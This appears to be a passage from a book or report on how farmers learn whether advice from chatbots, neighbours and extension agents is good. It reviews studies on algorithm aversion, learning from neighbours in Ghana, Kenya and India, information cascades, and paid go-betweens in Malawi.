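The classic evidence that people are harsher on machines comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some saw how well their own predictions did, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus for the next ten students.

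The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Yet in the four studies that tested the effect of seeing the model perform, participants who had seen it were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who saw both the model's results and the human results, although across the five studies 83% of them had seen the model do better. In a second task, about air travel, people's own errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but they did not consistently lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger ones.

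Later work narrowed this finding. In the first study, people had to use the model for all ten students or not at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers, even slightly. A farmer can adjust a chatbot's fertiliser advice, for example by applying 45 kg when it recommends 50. Other researchers found that people sometimes prefer algorithms, especially for tasks that seem objective. The 2015 studies also used a simple formula rather than a chatbot. People today often rely heavily on a chatbot from the start, as they did in the quizzes by Jones and colleagues.

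Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, tested more directly whether people judge the same record differently when it comes from an AI. In a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods published in advance, they recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from 810. Everyone saw the same 24 records, each showing eight successes or failures, and said whether they would count on the ninth result being a success. One group was told that the records came from an AI predicting share prices, another from a person doing the same, and a third from dice that had to beat a hidden number.

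People counted on the next outcome more often after a record of mostly successes than after one of mostly failures. The difference was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human and 30 for the dice. A simple test did not detect a difference between reactions to the AI and the human, but a more detailed analysis found that people reacted slightly less to the AI's record. After mostly failures, they were a little more willing to count on the AI than on the human, which is the opposite of what algorithm aversion would predict.

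Participants reacted most strongly to the records that were least informative about future success. The hidden number stayed the same throughout each dice record, so six successes in eight would mean about a 70% chance of another if all six numbers were equally likely. Daily changes in share prices are almost unpredictable, so the same record is much weaker evidence about an AI or a person.

For the AI and the human, it hardly mattered whether the successes came early or late. This differs from what happened with the Karnataka service, perhaps because participants here saw all eight results at once and had no time to form a first impression. If so, a farmer might judge a chatbot more fairly from a written list of past results than from experiencing them one by one.

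After these judgements, participants learned how well they had done and chose an AI or a human for a final round. Of those who had worked with the AI, 65% stayed with it after a good score and 47% after a bad one. Of those who had worked with the human, 25% stayed after a good score and 12% after a bad one. The difference between how people reacted to bad scores with the AI and with the human could be due to chance. The experiment took about 14 minutes, so it shows how people judge an adviser on a short record, but not how they treat one they have used for years.

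### The trap of quitting

A person who leaves an adviser after a bad result usually stops learning about that adviser. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They used it to explain why people and organisations can seem afraid of risk and change when they are only repeating what has worked. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that someone who learns this way corrects opinions that are too high but not those that are too low.

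Even a farmer who reasons correctly about each season can fall into the trap. Suppose, as before, that the Busia farmer thinks her chatbot is equally likely to pick the right sowing week 70% or 50% of the time, and that she always learns at harvest whether it was right. She expects it to be right 60% of the time. She is right 58% of the time on her own, so she follows it.

The chatbot is in fact a 70% adviser, but it fails in its first season. Her odds that it is a 70% adviser fall from 1 to 1 to 0.6 to 1, and the accuracy she expects from it falls to 57.5%. That is just below her own accuracy, so she stops asking it and goes back to her own judgement. The chatbot could be right in each of the next nine years without her knowing. If those nine successes had come before the failure, she would have seen all ten results, and her odds would be 12 to 1 in its favour.

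| | Chatbot right 70% of the time | Chatbot no better than a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Quit after the first season | 30% | 50% |
| Quit within ten seasons | 46% | 82% |
| Quit eventually | About 55% | All |

*Share of farmers who quit, if all start with the beliefs described above and never return.*

If a good chatbot has an unlucky start, the harm can be permanent, because a farmer who quits using it can't learn from her own harvests what she lost. Quitting lowers her accuracy by 12 percentage points, which means about one extra bad decision every eight years. A lucky start with a useless chatbot does only temporary harm, since she keeps using it and eventually sees it fail.

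Her mistake is to look only one season ahead. Following the chatbot for another year would lower her expected accuracy by half a percentage point, but it might keep her from abandoning an adviser that would help her much more in later seasons. A farmer with decades of farming ahead should therefore be slower to abandon the chatbot than one who is about to retire. If luck makes good advice look bad or bad advice look good in 30% of seasons, and she doesn't allow for it, her chance of leaving this good adviser after one harvest rises from 30% to 42%.

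The Karnataka farmers mostly answered fewer calls rather than leaving for good. Denrell extends the argument to people who cut back like this. They can still correct a bad opinion, but more slowly, because they see less evidence. The phone service also kept calling every five days, which made it easy to return. A chatbot that waits for a farmer to ask a question doesn't give her that reminder.

### When neighbours can break the trap

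A neighbour who still uses the chatbot can provide the evidence the farmer no longer collects herself. In the example, one success on a neighbour's farm would raise the farmer's odds to 0.84 to 1 and her expected accuracy to 59%, enough for her to try the chatbot again. But she has to know that the neighbour followed the advice, and their fields must be similar.

A farmer who no longer answers the calls can check rain forecasts most easily, because she only needs to hear the forecast and watch the sky. In Karnataka, 79% of the users surveyed said they shared forecasts with others. The Innovation Commission (2025), at the University of Chicago, reports that such sharing benefits whole communities even when only some farmers receive the forecasts directly. The farmer may still hear enough forecasts from others to notice that they have been right.

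Neighbours are much less help if they all had the same bad luck. Suppose ten farmers with the beliefs in the example start using the 70% chatbot in the same year. If their results are independent, the chance that all ten quit after the first season is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If one drought decides the result for everyone, the chance is 30%, and no one in the group is left using the chatbot for the others to learn from. Farmers who start in different years are more likely to have a neighbour still using the chatbot when their own first season goes badly.

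## Learning from neighbours' harvests

With two adjacent plots, the Busia farmer would need about 28 seasons to detect a 10% gain from the chatbot's dose. Thirty farmers with such plots would have 30 comparisons after one harvest, enough to detect that gain if their results were independent. But farms in one village have much the same weather, and farmers often know little about what their neighbours applied or harvested. Economists have found that farmers learn a good deal from each other in some places and almost nothing in others.

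### What thirty farms are worth

When farms share rain or pests, each result partly repeats the others. Suppose *k* farms give equally noisy results and the correlation between any two is ρ. If one result has variance σ², the average of all *k* has variance σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) ÷ *k*, while an average of *n* independent results has variance σ² ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent farms that would be equally informative:

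effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With 30 farms and a correlation of 0.1, this is 30 ÷ 3.9, or about 7.7. It cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 here, however many farms join.

| Correlation between farms | 10 farms | 30 farms | 100 farms | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

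*Effective number of independent farms.*

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that the same loss affects any set of sources with related errors, and that the value of one more source can fall very quickly. At a correlation of 0.1, the thirty farmers would need about four seasons instead of one, and even a thousand farmers would need about three.

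The relevant correlation is between the farmers' comparisons. It can be much lower than the correlation between their harvests because weather that affects both of a farmer's plots equally cancels out, though weather that changes the value of the advice does not. In the earlier example, the gain averaged 10% but varied across the whole district from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The correlation between farms' comparisons is then about 0.38, so thirty farms provide about as much information as two and a half independent ones.

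Few farmers keep paired plots, so they are more likely to compare people who used the chatbot with people who did not. With 15 farmers in each group and the same 30% variation in yields, detecting a 10% gain would take about nine seasons if the groups differed only by chance. But they probably differ in other ways. Farmers who try a chatbot first may have better land or more money for weeding, and collecting results for more seasons would not remove that advantage.

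### What farmers know about each other's fields

Pooling also requires farmers to know what happened on other farms. Conley and Udry (2001), in *Social Learning Through Networks*, checked this among about 450 people in Ghana's Eastern Region, where farmers had begun growing pineapple for export. They matched each person at random with ten others from the same village. One person had received farming advice from the other in only 11% of pairs, though in 30% the respondent said they could approach the other about fertiliser.

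Detailed knowledge was much rarer. When the economists matched villagers with pineapple plots that others in the village cultivated, the villagers could say something about the inputs or the harvest for about 7% of the plots. They could put a number on any chemical used or on the pineapples harvested in less than a third of those cases. Most knew only whether the other farmer had done better or worse than the village average, or than they had themselves.

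A farmer choosing a fertiliser dose can lose money by applying too little or too much. If a neighbour's harvest disappoints, she needs to know how much the neighbour applied, and even then she may not know whether it was too much or too little. In Conley and Udry's model of this problem, a neighbour's season is as informative as her own only if she can observe it equally well. If vague reports add as much noise as the season itself contains, she should give the neighbour's season half the weight of her own.

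A farmer can sometimes learn from farmers she never speaks to. Suppose she talks to a neighbour who talks to a third farmer across the village. If the neighbour doubles her fertiliser dose after an ordinary harvest of her own, the first farmer can infer that the third had good results with more fertiliser. But the inference works only if she knows what the neighbour had seen and how the neighbour reasons, both of which are hard to know.

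### Pineapple growers in Ghana

The best-known evidence that farmers do learn from neighbours comes from the same part of Ghana. For *Learning About a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2008) interviewed 180 households in three villages about every six weeks from 1996 to 1998. The share of farmers there growing pineapple had risen from under 10% in 1990 to over 46% by 1997. Farmers were used to growing maize and cassava without chemicals, and they disagreed about how much fertiliser pineapple needed.

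The economists identified each farmer's information neighbours by asking, about each of seven people chosen at random from the village sample, "Have you ever gone to ___ for advice about your farm?" If either person said yes, the two counted as linked. The median farmer had two links, which is an undercount because the question covered only seven people. Many links ran between distant parts of a village, which later proved essential.

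In the learning model, the value of a crop equals the growing conditions multiplied by the sum of luck and the average output at the chosen dose of fertiliser. Farmers can see the growing conditions but don't know the average output at each dose. A harvest changes their opinion only of the dose that produced it. If a neighbour does well with a lot of fertiliser, they think better of using a lot but no worse of using none. Farmers with more experience change their opinions less.

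A profit counts as surprising only in comparison with what a farmer could have expected. Conley and Udry took the median profit on plots that were usually within a kilometre, had received their fertiliser at the same time or up to about four months earlier, and fell in the same category (some fertiliser or none). A profit above this median was good news about the neighbour's dose, and one below it was bad news. They then calculated an index for each farmer who was about to fertilise a new planting:

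index = (neighbour's dose − farmer's last dose) ÷ farmer's experience

The index is zero if the neighbour did no better than expected. It is large and positive when a beginner sees a neighbour do surprisingly well with much more fertiliser than the beginner used, and negative when the successful neighbour used less.

Farmers in one corner of a village may all change how much fertiliser they use because of local rain or weeds, without learning anything from each other. The economists therefore also accounted for how much fertiliser farmers on nearby plots were using, whether or not the neighbours talked to each other. This left 107 changes in fertiliser use by 47 farmers.

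Bad news about a farmer's own last choice made him much more likely to abandon it. When the share of such news in what he had observed rose by one standard deviation, the estimated probability of switching between some fertiliser and none rose from 13% to about 72%. Bad news about the alternative lowered the probability to about 5%. Good news had no clear effect on whether farmers switched, but it affected how much fertiliser they used. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 4 cedis more fertiliser per plant, compared with an average of about 2 cedis.

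| Whose response, or whose good news | Change in fertiliser per unit of the index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All farmers | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Response of beginners | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| Response of experienced growers | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| News from experienced growers | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| News from beginners | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| News from farmers of similar wealth | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| News from farmers of different wealth | −0.41 | 0.32 |
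| News from farmers with the same soil type | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| News from farmers with a different soil type | 0.91 | 0.19 |

*Estimates from Conley and Udry. Fertiliser is in cedis per plant. Beginners took up pineapple in 1994 or later.*

Good news from neighbours strongly influenced beginners but had little effect on experienced growers. Farmers responded to successes by experienced growers and by people about as rich as themselves. They responded about equally to neighbours with the same soil and neighbours with different soil, even though soil should affect how much fertiliser to use. However, the study distinguished only sandy soil from clay. Among 19 farmers who already had fruit on one planting when they fertilised another, good news from their own plots had about the same effect as good news from neighbours.

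### The check with maize and cassava

Conley and Udry tested their method on maize and cassava, where it should find no learning. Farmers in these villages had grown the two crops together since the 1930s, so they had little left to learn about how much labour the crops needed. If the method still showed farmers copying successful neighbours, it would be detecting something other than learning.

For pineapple, where labour and fertiliser are used in nearly fixed proportions, farmers moved their labour towards the amounts that had worked better than expected for their information neighbours. For maize and cassava, there was no clear response (estimate 0.13, standard error 0.14).

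The economists then repeated the maize and cassava test, this time comparing farmers with those who farmed nearby instead of those they exchanged advice with. Farmers now did seem to follow successful neighbours (an estimate of 0.32, with a standard error of 0.12), but they were all reacting to the same local conditions. A researcher who knew only where the plots were would have reported that farmers were learning from each other about crops everyone already understood. The Busia farmer can make the same mistake if she sees several neighbours change their fertiliser after a wet spring and assumes they have discovered something.

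The pineapple sample is small, and only 25 of the 107 changes came from beginners. People also choose whom they ask for advice, but those choices are less likely to explain the main result because it held when the economists replaced the reported links with links predicted from age, clan, distance and similar facts.

Learning from neighbours didn't always help. Conley and Udry believe the best dose was well above what most growers used. One reason is that nearly all the growers were using fertiliser when the researchers returned years later. About a quarter of the farmers moved towards higher doses after good news about those doses, and their profits grew by 122 cedis per plant on average. About as many cut their fertiliser after a neighbour had, by luck, done surprisingly well with little, and their profits grew by only 62 cedis per plant.

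### Waiting for someone else to try it

A farmer who can learn from her neighbours' tests has less reason to run her own. Suppose testing the dose the chatbot recommends would use up one sack of maize, and the knowledge would be worth half a sack to each of ten farmers. The village would be four sacks better off, but the farmer who ran the test would be half a sack worse off. If each farmer thinks only of her own store, nobody runs the test.

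In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) looked for this problem in a national survey of rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when new high-yielding seed varieties were spreading. Farmers had to learn how to manage the new seed, and they made more profit from it as they and their neighbours gained experience. A farmer's own experience mattered much more than the neighbours', according to *Technology Lecture 1*, Olken's (2008) slides on the study.

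In the model, a farmer's remaining uncertainty about the best way to use the seed is

variance = 1 ÷ (*a* + *bS* + *cN*)

where *S* is her own experience, *N* is her neighbours' average experience, and *a*, *b* and *c* measure how much she knew at the start and how much she learns from each kind of experience. Because everything is added together below the line, each new planting reduces the variance by less when others have already planted a lot. A farmer who expects her neighbours to plant the seed next year therefore gains less by planting it this year.

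Foster and Rosenzweig found signs that farmers waited for their neighbours to try new seed first. Farmers whose neighbours owned more farm assets, and so were more likely to try the seed, planted less of it themselves. In simulations, learning from neighbours raised profits but slowed the spread of the seed, because so many farmers waited. The evidence for waiting is indirect, since rich neighbours may affect a farmer in other ways, such as by driving up wages.

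Waiting can be sensible. A Busia farmer who lets her cousin try the chatbot first risks nothing and may learn something by August, but if the cousin also waits, neither learns anything.

### Why wheat growers learned more than rice growers

Even a careful report from a neighbour is of little use if the neighbour's field is too different. *Social learning in a heterogeneous population* (Munshi, 2004) compared wheat and rice during the Green Revolution. Growing conditions varied more in the rice regions, and the new rice varieties were more sensitive to features of a farm that other people could not see. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experiences, while rice growers did not and seem to have made up for it by experimenting more on their own land.

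Seeing more neighbours' harvests gives a farmer a better estimate of the average gain, but her own field may differ from the average. Suppose the chatbot's dose raises yields by 10% on the average farm in the village, but the true gain varies from farm to farm with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even a farmer who knew this average exactly would face about a one in four chance that the dose would reduce her own yield. If she could see why the gains differed, she could give more weight to fields like hers. Otherwise, she has to test the dose herself.

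African maize may be closer to rice than to wheat in this respect. The wide range of Burke and colleagues' estimates for Zambia suggests that two neighbours could both report accurately and still mislead each other. A chatbot that adjusts its recommended dose to each field might make neighbours' results easier to use, because farmers would be judging whether its advice works rather than whether 50 kg works. But its advice may be much better on some soils than on others.

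### Where neighbours taught little

In Busia, neighbours' results seem to have mattered little. Olken summarises a 2006 paper in which Duflo, Kremer and Robinson followed farmers after fertiliser trials on their land. Farmers who had hosted a trial were 10 to 17 percentage points more likely to use fertiliser later. The economists also asked farmers to name people they talked to about agriculture, and invited one of those people, chosen at random, to discuss the results. At first, being invited had about as much effect as hosting a trial, but the effect faded faster. Neighbours who were not invited did not change their fertiliser use. Only 46% of farmers could say what their neighbours had planted.

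Farmers in Busia could learn from someone else's plot if a researcher brought them to discuss it, but the results rarely spread to other farmers. Even a trial on a farmer's own land had a modest effect, so a lack of information only partly explained why so few used fertiliser.

A much larger experiment, described in J-PAL's *Overcoming Barriers to Fertilizer Use in Kenya*, brought together 26,856 farmers through 184 rural primary schools in western Kenya, beginning in 2010. At some schools, the researchers tried to get farmers talking by having them form discussion groups. They arranged the first meeting and suggested farming topics but gave no advice. The groups had no effect on fertiliser use, and their members became less likely to talk about top dressing.

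Giving some farmers a measuring spoon worked better. A random 15% of farmers at each school received a blue half-teaspoon measure and an explanation of the returns from using that much fertiliser per plant. These farmers were 12 percentage points more likely than others to have talked about top dressing in the past year. Among farmers who knew someone with a spoon, 21% could name the recommended amount, compared with 11% of farmers who didn't know anyone with one.

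In *Blue Spoons*, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference to reputation. Farmers don't want to become known for passing on false information, and a spoon leaves little room for error. If they are right, the Busia farmer might keep quiet about a dose that a chatbot calculated for her field alone, since she could not be sure it would suit anyone else's. But a screenshot would be easy to pass on, so the dose might still reach farmers whose fields it doesn't suit.

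A recommendation spread with the spoon, though, and a farmer can repeat a recommendation without having seen a harvest. This one was sound, but a bad dose could have spread the same way.

The villages in Ghana and Kenya differed in several ways that could explain the contrasting results. In Ghana, pineapple was new and profitable, its growers had nearly six times the non-land wealth of other farmers, and experienced growers were much more likely than other villagers to ask each other for advice. Maize in Busia, Kenya, was an old crop that people may have felt they understood, much like maize and cassava in Ghana. A chatbot that gives advice about maize is a new source of information about an old crop, so neither case matches it closely.

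### When one farmer's gain is another's loss

*Chat Over Coffee* (Duflo, Keniston and colleagues, 2026), a study of a training programme for coffee growers in Rwanda, raises a different problem with comparing neighbours. In 27 villages, 1,594 farmers signed up, and the researchers randomly chose a quarter, half or three quarters of them in each village to attend. Trained farmers knew much more about the methods than untrained applicants in the same village. But none of this knowledge reached the untrained farmers who had talked about coffee with them before the programme, or those with neighbouring plots.

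Trained farmers harvested 6.1% more than untrained ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Untrained farmers harvested 27% less in villages where three quarters of applicants had been trained than in villages where a quarter had, while the yields of trained farmers did not rise. The trained farmers had made new friends, nearly all from their own training groups, and they seem to have shared labour, mulch and fertiliser with each other, leaving less for everyone else. Anyone comparing the two groups' harvests might therefore have mistaken the untrained farmers' losses for a benefit of the training.

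These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 27 villages, and Duflo, Keniston and colleagues call much of the evidence suggestive. The same problem could arise with any advice that leads people to use more of something scarce. If farmers who follow the chatbot hire all the available workers at weeding time, their neighbours' harvests will fall, and its advice will look better than it is.

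### Copying without seeing the harvest

Farmers can easily see what a neighbour does, but the result comes months later and may stay private. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who copy each other can all make the wrong choice. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose thirty farmers decide one after another whether to use a chatbot. Each has tried its advice on a few rows, a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier farmers chose but not how their tests turned out. The first farmer follows her own test. The second follows hers too, even if it disagrees with the first farmer's choice, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. If both choose the chatbot, the third should join them whatever her own test showed, because two tests favour the chatbot and at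 most one opposes it. Her choice therefore doesn't show how her test turned out, so the fourth farmer and everyone after her are in the same position and join as well.

If the first two farmers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. Eventually a pair agrees, and the village settles on their choice. Any given pair has a 0.49 probability of both being right and a 0.09 probability of both being wrong, so the village settles on the wrong choice in 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 16%, of cases. If the farmers had pooled all thirty tests and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 1% of the time.

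It is reasonable for a farmer to join the cascade, because she will be right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% if she relied on her own test. But later farmers can't tell from her choice what her test showed, so the village has evidence from only two farmers when it appears to have evidence from thirty.

Chance therefore plays a large part in what a village comes to believe. Munshi (2008), in *Information Networks in Dynamic Agrarian Economies*, notes that otherwise identical communities can respond very differently to the same programme because they happened to get different early signals. Harvests can correct a mistaken belief that has spread between neighbours, as when bad news led Ghanaian pineapple growers to change their methods, but if the belief causes only a small loss, the loss might go unnoticed for decades.

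Publishing how many farmers use a chatbot would not necessarily help. *Inertia in Social Learning from a Summary Statistic* (Larson, 2011) models people who see only a summary of past choices. These people cannot correct for the influence of earlier choices on later ones, so even a few old choices in the summary can cause long-lasting errors. If the Busia farmer read that 80% of local farmers use a certain dose, she would not know how many had tested it and how many had followed the previous year's figure.

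### Hearing one story several times

Farmers who talk to each other can share reasons and results as well as choices, but they may count the same harvest more than once. Suppose the chatbot's advice failed on one farm, and the Busia farmer hears about it from her cousin, a seed dealer and the woman from church. One failure should multiply her odds in the chatbot's favour by 0.6. If she treats the three accounts as separate failures, she multiplies the odds by 0.6³, or about 0.22.

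The overlap may be only partial, as it is among the experts in Clemen's (1987) *Combining Overlapping Information*. Three friends might each judge the chatbot by averaging their own result with that of the same well-known farmer, so that together they have seen four harvests. If the Busia farmer averages their three opinions, the well-known farmer's harvest gets half the weight, and the answer is only as precise as an average of three independent harvests. If she assumes that each friend saw two different harvests, she will think it is as precise as an average of six.

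In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of their own and their contacts' opinions. They don't ask where those opinions came from, so they can count the same evidence more than once. Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri compared this habit with Bayesian reasoning in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020). Participants used a private clue to guess which of two possibilities was true, then revised their guesses after seeing those of their contacts. The economists estimated that about 10% of participants in Indian villages were Bayesian, compared with about half of the Mexican students.

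Simple averaging can still work well. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that a group of DeGroot learners gets closer to the truth as it grows, if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. The result requires the learners' starting opinions to be right on average and to have independent errors.

A village with one very popular farmer fails this condition. Suppose she talks to all 29 others, who talk only to her, and everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and to each one they hear. In the long run, her starting opinion accounts for 34% of what the village believes, and each of the others accounts for about 2%. The final opinion is as accurate as an average of 7.6 independent opinions. A correlation of 0.1 among thirty farms caused nearly the same loss. If the village grew to a thousand people, she would still account for a third, and the effective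 number of independent opinions would stay below nine however large the village became.

Local manners can limit the damage. In the Ghanaian villages, people considered it improper gossip for two farmers to discuss a third person's farm. This kept useful results from spreading, but it also made a farmer unlikely to hear about the same harvest from several people.

### One AI adviser for a whole village

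None of this research involved an AI adviser, so we can only infer what happens when a whole village relies on one. The first likely effect is that farmers share the same errors. Suppose thirty farmers each ask a different uncle, and each uncle misses the best dose by about 20 kg, some too high and some too low. Their average would be off by only about 4 kg, and a few farmers would apply nearly the right amount. If they all ask a chatbot that errs by 10 kg in the same direction everywhere, perhaps because its soil map is wrong for the district, each farmer typically gets a better dose than before. But because no one tries the best dose, the farmers can't discover it by comparing harvests.

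Farmers would also lose the people they could compare themselves with. Thirty farmers learn fastest about a chatbot when half of them follow it.

| Farmers who follow the chatbot | Farmers who don't | Seasons needed to detect a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 24 | 6 | 15 |
| 27 | 3 | 26 |
| 29 | 1 | 73 |
| 30 | 0 | Never |

*Assumes a standard deviation of 30% in yields, a constant gain, and no differences between the groups except chance and the advice.*

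The more persuasive the chatbot is, the harder it is to find out whether its advice is good, because fewer farmers go without it. Farmers could compare their harvests with those from before they had the chatbot, but the difference in weather would affect all thirty results at once. They could also compare their harvests with those in the next village, if people there don't use the chatbot and have similar land.

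The farmers might feel surer of the advice because everyone agrees. But a farmer whose cousin, dealer and friend all recommend 50 kg has heard only one opinion if all three asked the same chatbot. The chatbot could influence the village more than the popular farmer does, because the popular farmer listens to the others. In DeGroot's model, if everyone gives some weight to an adviser whose answer never changes, and nobody gathers new evidence, the whole village eventually adopts that answer, though it takes longer if they give the adviser less weight.

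Real chatbots may be less uniform, because they can give different answers to differently worded questions. Farmers who can't afford the full dose will also apply less. Both leave some variation to learn from. A company serving many districts could also compare far more harvests than any group of neighbours, provided farmers report their harvests and some don't follow the advice.

Thirty followers could also restore the comparison by each leaving a strip at their old dose. With a correlation of 0.1 between farms, they would again need about four seasons to detect a 10% gain. But if the chatbot's advice is good, each farmer loses some maize on her strip while everyone learns from the result, so she may leave the testing to others. The company could choose a few farmers at random each year and pay them for the maize they lose.

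## Extension agents, phone services and farm chatbots

Farm advice seldom spreads by itself, so many governments employ extension agents to spread it. In western Kenya, the fertiliser recommendation spread after researchers handed out measuring spoons.

A go-between such as an extension agent can change how much a farmer relies on advice. Suppose an agent brings the Busia farmer the dose that the chatbot recommends. If she has known him for years, she may act on it because she trusts him, even though it is the same dose she saw on her phone. He can also adapt it, perhaps by telling her to skip the corner that floods, or demonstrate it on a few rows. But go-betweens may have their own motives. The agent's ministry may judge him by how many farmers take up a method, and a fertiliser dealer earns more when the farmer buys more.

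The agent's reputation improves the farmer's decision only if the agent has some way to judge the dose. He sees more harvests than she does, but he learns less from farms that share the same weather than he would from the same number of farms with different weather.

### Who persuades farmers in Malawi

In *Social Learning and Communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2014) tested which go-betweens persuade farmers in 168 villages in Malawi, and whether rewards make them more effective. More than half of the government's posts for extension agents in Malawi were vacant, and the average agent in the study was responsible for 2,450 households. The economists published the work in 2019 as *Social learning and incentives for experimentation and communication*.

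The trial promoted pit planting (sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water) in four dry districts and a method of composting in four wetter ones. Few farmers knew either method. In 120 of the villages, chosen at random, the job of spreading the method went to the extension agent alone, to one "lead farmer" or to five "peer farmers". Lead farmers were better educated and had more land than most. Villagers picked the peer farmers for being ordinary. The other 48 villages got no programme.

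About half of the go-betweens could also earn a reward. In the first year they had to raise their village's average score on a test about the method by 20 percentage points, and in the second year they had to raise use of the method by 20 points. An agent could win a bicycle, a lead farmer a large bag of fertiliser, and each peer farmer a package of seed. Whichever type of go-between a village had, the rewards were worth about $80 in total.

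| Who spread the method | Pit planting, no reward | Pit planting, reward | Composting, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | 2.2 | 5.5 | 19.0 |
| Lead farmer | About 0 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Five peer farmers | 1.7 | 10.2 | 26.1 |

*Increase in the share of other farmers using the method after two years, in percentage points, compared with villages that had no programme. Estimates from BenYishay and Mobarak. Farmers reported their own pit planting.*

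Without a reward, the peer farmers barely learned the method, so they had little to pass on. The reward raised their test scores by about 20 points and more than doubled the share of villagers who said the peer farmers had held a training session or demonstration. J-PAL's summary of the same trial, *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, reports larger effects for rewarded peer farmers (14 points for pit planting and 39 for composting), but both accounts rank this group first.

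In villages without the programme, people rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and more skilled than peer farmers, but rewarded peer farmers were more persuasive. People were more likely to think the average peer farmer had a farm about the size of their own (43%, compared with 34% for the lead farmer), and the most persuasive peer farmers were those whose land and inputs most resembled the listener's. Five peer farmers can also reach more households than one lead farmer. But when BenYishay and Mobarak kept the number of go-betweens per household similar, by comparing large villages that had peer farmers with small villages that had a lead farmer, rewarded peer farmers still led by 23 points.

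Their explanation is that a farmer wants to know how a method would work on her own land, and advice from a very different farm tells her less about that. In their model, her remaining uncertainty after hearing the advice is

variance = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ σ² + ρ² ÷ *d*²)

where σ² is her uncertainty beforehand, ρ is how much effort the go-between puts into explaining, and *d* is how much his farm differs from hers. Suppose σ² is 1 and she will try pit planting once the variance falls below 0.7. A peer farmer at a distance of 1 who makes an effort of 1 brings it down to 0.5, so she tries it. A lead farmer at a distance of 2 who makes the same effort only brings it down to 0.8. He would have to work about a third harder to persuade her. If neither makes any effort, her uncertainty stays where it was, which fits what happened with the unrewarded peer farmers.

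One result fits less well. After the first year, villagers knew much more about the method when an unrewarded agent had taught them (18 to 20 points above villages without the programme) than when a rewarded agent had (6 points). BenYishay and Mobarak call this difference surprising, and it mostly disappeared when they looked at adoption a year later.

Villagers rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and knowledgeable than unrewarded ones, although the reward might have been a reason for suspicion. It depended on how many people took up the method, not on whether their harvests improved. Pit planting did raise yields, so the peer farmers' interests matched their neighbours', but they would have earned the same seed for persuading as many people to adopt a useless method. The ratings are therefore reassuring about the programme, but less so about villagers' ability to protect themselves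 from bad advice. A company that paid agents for each farmer they signed up to a chatbot would create the same risk, because the agents would be paid whether or not the advice helped.

### One contact or two

A farmer may want to hear about a method from more than one person before she takes it seriously. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues explain why this could be reasonable. Learning a method takes time and asking about it can be embarrassing, so a farmer does not bother unless enough people around her know about it to change her mind. In their model, she needs more informed contacts when the expected benefit is small or each person's report is noisy. Both conditions apply to a modest change in fertiliser.

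Advice spreads much further if a farmer needs only one informed contact rather than two. Beaman and colleagues give the example of an imaginary network of eight farmers, two of whom receive training. If one informed contact is enough, 70% of the possible pairs of trainees would inform everyone within two rounds of conversation. If farmers need two, no pair ever informs more than three of the other six, and 40% of pairs inform nobody else.

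The economists then trained two farmers in pit planting in each of 200 Malawian villages. In 50 villages, extension agents chose the pair as they normally would. In the other 150, the economists chose, and in 50 of those they used a map of who discussed farming with whom to find two well-connected farmers with contacts in common. After three years, at least one other farmer in the survey had taken up pit planting in 85% of the villages with two well-connected trainees, compared with 54% of those where agents had chosen. Overall adoption was low, at about 11% and 7.5% respectively, and that difference could be due to chance.

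| In touch with | Had heard of pit planting, year 1 | Knew how to do it, year 1 | Had adopted it, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained farmer | +0.2 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Both trained farmers | +8.4 | +6.2 | +3.9 |

*Difference in percentage points from farmers with no close link to either trained farmer, from Beaman and colleagues. Among those farmers the shares were 22%, 6% and 4%.*

Two contacts clearly improved farmers' knowledge more than one did. The evidence on adoption is weaker, because the difference between one contact and two could be due to chance, and by the third year adoption in neither group was clearly higher than among farmers without a link.

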